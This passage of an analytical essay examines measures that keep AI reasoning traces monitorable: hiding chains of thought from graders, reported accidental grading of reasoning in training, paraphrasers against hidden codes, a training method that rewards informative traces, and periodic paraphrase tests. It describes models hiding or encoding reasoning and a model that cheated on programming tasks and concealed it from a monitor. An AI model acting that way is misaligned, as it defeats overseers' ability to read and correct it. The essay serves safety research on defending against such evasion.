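Hiding the chain of thought from graders is the measure that developers have adopted most openly to keep reasoning readable, and it is among the least burdensome. During reinforcement learning, automated graders often score a model's work, and a grader that reads the chain of thought may reward reasoning that merely looks good. OpenAI has committed to not applying optimisation pressure directly to the reasoning of its frontier models, which in practice means keeping that reasoning hidden from the graders.

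A developer that adopts the measure gives up some benefits to avoid teaching the model to hide its reasoning. Schulz notes that rewarding a model for reasoning that satisfies a monitor can improve its performance and suppress some bad behaviour, at least at first. The developer might also want cleaner reasoning to show to users, or fear the legal consequences of an incriminating trace. But the measure needs no second model and adds no delay.

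Even so, companies have failed to apply it reliably. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during Claude Mythos's training. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI disclosed that graders had read reasoning in some of its training runs. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences.

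These mistakes show that a safeguard can fail without anyone noticing, not that the companies were unwilling to accept its drawbacks. A paraphraser has many more parts that could break. A bug that let 8% of rollouts through unchanged would probably do little harm by itself, because shorthand would still fail in the other 92%. A bug that gave the policy access to its original wording in every rollout would remove the protection entirely, and the only symptom might be a rise in accuracy, which developers would welcome.

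### What is known about developers' use of paraphrasers

Anthropic has tested its models with paraphrasing, but no frontier developer appears to have published a training run that uses it. Developers may still use it in unpublished runs.

Companies keep much of their training secret. The public learned about Astra's looped design from a news report, and Pachocki promised further details only afterwards. A developer that had tried a paraphraser and abandoned it would have even less reason to say so. The Astra system card lists work OpenAI is doing in response to the decline in monitorability, including methods for reading a model's internal activations and "training schemes which encourage monitorability without incentivizing obfuscation". The list doesn't name paraphrasing, but its description of the training schemes is broad enough to include it.

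A full account of a model's training that included no paraphrasing would be stronger evidence that the developer didn't use it. DeepSeek's description of R1 comes close, since it covers the reinforcement learning in detail and mentions no paraphrasing step. For OpenAI's models, the best evidence may be the traces printed in the Astra card, where GPT-5.6 Sol writes in clipped fragments such as "Could avoid letters entirely? Need reason." A model given fluent paraphrases throughout training would probably have picked up some of their style, as von Recum and colleagues' models did after a single paraphrase. The fragments therefore suggest that OpenAI did not paraphrase this model's reasoning during training, but they don't rule it out, and they aren't evidence about experiments on models that OpenAI never released.

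### Training a model to be monitorable

A developer worried about Astra's kind of decline has a more direct remedy than a paraphraser. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, add a short stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning helps to predict its output. For each question x, the model writes n traces, each followed by an output. The reward for trace zᵢ and output oᵢ is

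rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) · [ log π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log( (1/n) Σₖ π(oᵢ | x, zₖ) ) ]

where |oᵢ| is the length of the output. The formula compares how probable the output is after its own trace with how probable it is, on average, after all the traces in the group. In Sarah's shopping problem, suppose one attempt misreads the price of the pens and answers 20 while the others answer 16. If its trace states that the pens add $8, then 20 is much more likely after that trace than after the others, and the trace earns a reward. An empty trace would earn little, because it says nothing about which answer is coming.

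The method focuses on the least informative traces and penalises the model for changing which outputs follow from a given trace. It uses no monitor during training, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to fool. It also needs little extra sampling, because reinforcement learning already produces groups of attempts. Scoring every output against every trace in a group of 16 would add about 13% to the operations in an ordinary training step, if outputs are a twentieth as long as traces and the trainer processes each trace only once.

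Anwar and colleagues first made GPT-OSS-120B harder to monitor by training it to write shorter traces. On graduate-level science questions, their method then recovered 56% of the lost monitorability, as judged by another model, while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On AIME mathematics problems, it recovered only 24%. Task scores held steady or improved. They also applied the method to a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and conceal it. A monitor caught 1.4% of its cheating before the extra training and 37% afterwards, and the model also cheated much less often.

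The results come from open-weight models, most of which the researchers had damaged on purpose, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a frontier model whose reasoning had become sparse on its own. Under the looser of two settings, the method also lengthened an undamaged GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning from 71 sentences per trace to 115, which would make every answer slower and more expensive.

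The method is a poor substitute for a paraphraser as a defense against hidden codes. The policy itself estimates the probabilities in the formula and can read its own code, so a coded trace could score as high as a plain one. The penalty discourages the policy from giving words new private meanings, but not from using those it had before this stage began.

The options therefore deal with different problems:

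| Option | Extra computation | Hidden codes | Missing reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing in every rollout | About double in training | Removes many | No help |
| Keeping reasoning from graders | Almost none | Removes one cause | Removes one cause |
| Smaller model, longer reasoning | More at deployment | No direct effect | Helps |
| Training for monitorability | A short extra stage, longer traces | Discourages new ones | Helps |
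| Paraphrasing as a periodic test | Under 1% of training | May detect them | No help |

On the evidence from Astra, a developer with a limited budget for readability would do better to spend it on missing reasoning first.

### Paraphrasing as a periodic test

A developer that doesn't paraphrase during training can still look for codes. Schulz suggests training without a paraphraser and adding one afterwards as a check, and a developer could extend this by repeating the check during training. It would save a copy of the policy at regular intervals and have it solve the same set of problems twice, pausing it after each chunk in both runs but rewording the chunks in only one.

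Suppose a training run includes 5 million rollouts, and the developer tests ten copies of the policy on 5,000 problems each. With a paraphraser a tenth the size of the policy, the tests would take about 0.5% as much computation as the run. The tests also wouldn't change the policy's training, so they couldn't reduce its accuracy.

Repeating the test throughout the run makes a drop in accuracy easier to interpret. If the drop stays near three points for most of the run and then grows to nine, unfamiliar text is a less convincing explanation, because the paraphraser has not changed. The policy might have developed a code, or its reasoning might have become too advanced for the paraphraser to follow. Testing with a stronger paraphraser would help distinguish between these two explanations.

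The developer could then use the paraphraser only if it proved necessary. If the gap opened between the sixth and seventh tests, the developer could return to the sixth copy and train with a paraphraser from there. This would mean repeating a tenth of the run and using about twice the computation for the last 40%. The whole run would take about 51% more computation than an ordinary run, compared with 103% more for paraphrasing from the start. If one run in ten failed the test, the average extra computation would be about 6%. This assumes that the sixth copy had not already begun to use the code and that it could adapt to the paraphraser in the remaining time.

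The weak point is how the developer would respond to a bad result. By then, it would have spent most of its budget, a competitor might be about to release a model, and the evidence could be interpreted as harmless. Setting a threshold before training would make the result harder to dismiss. OpenAI has said that it will not accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models' alignment generalises, but the system card does not specify the limit.
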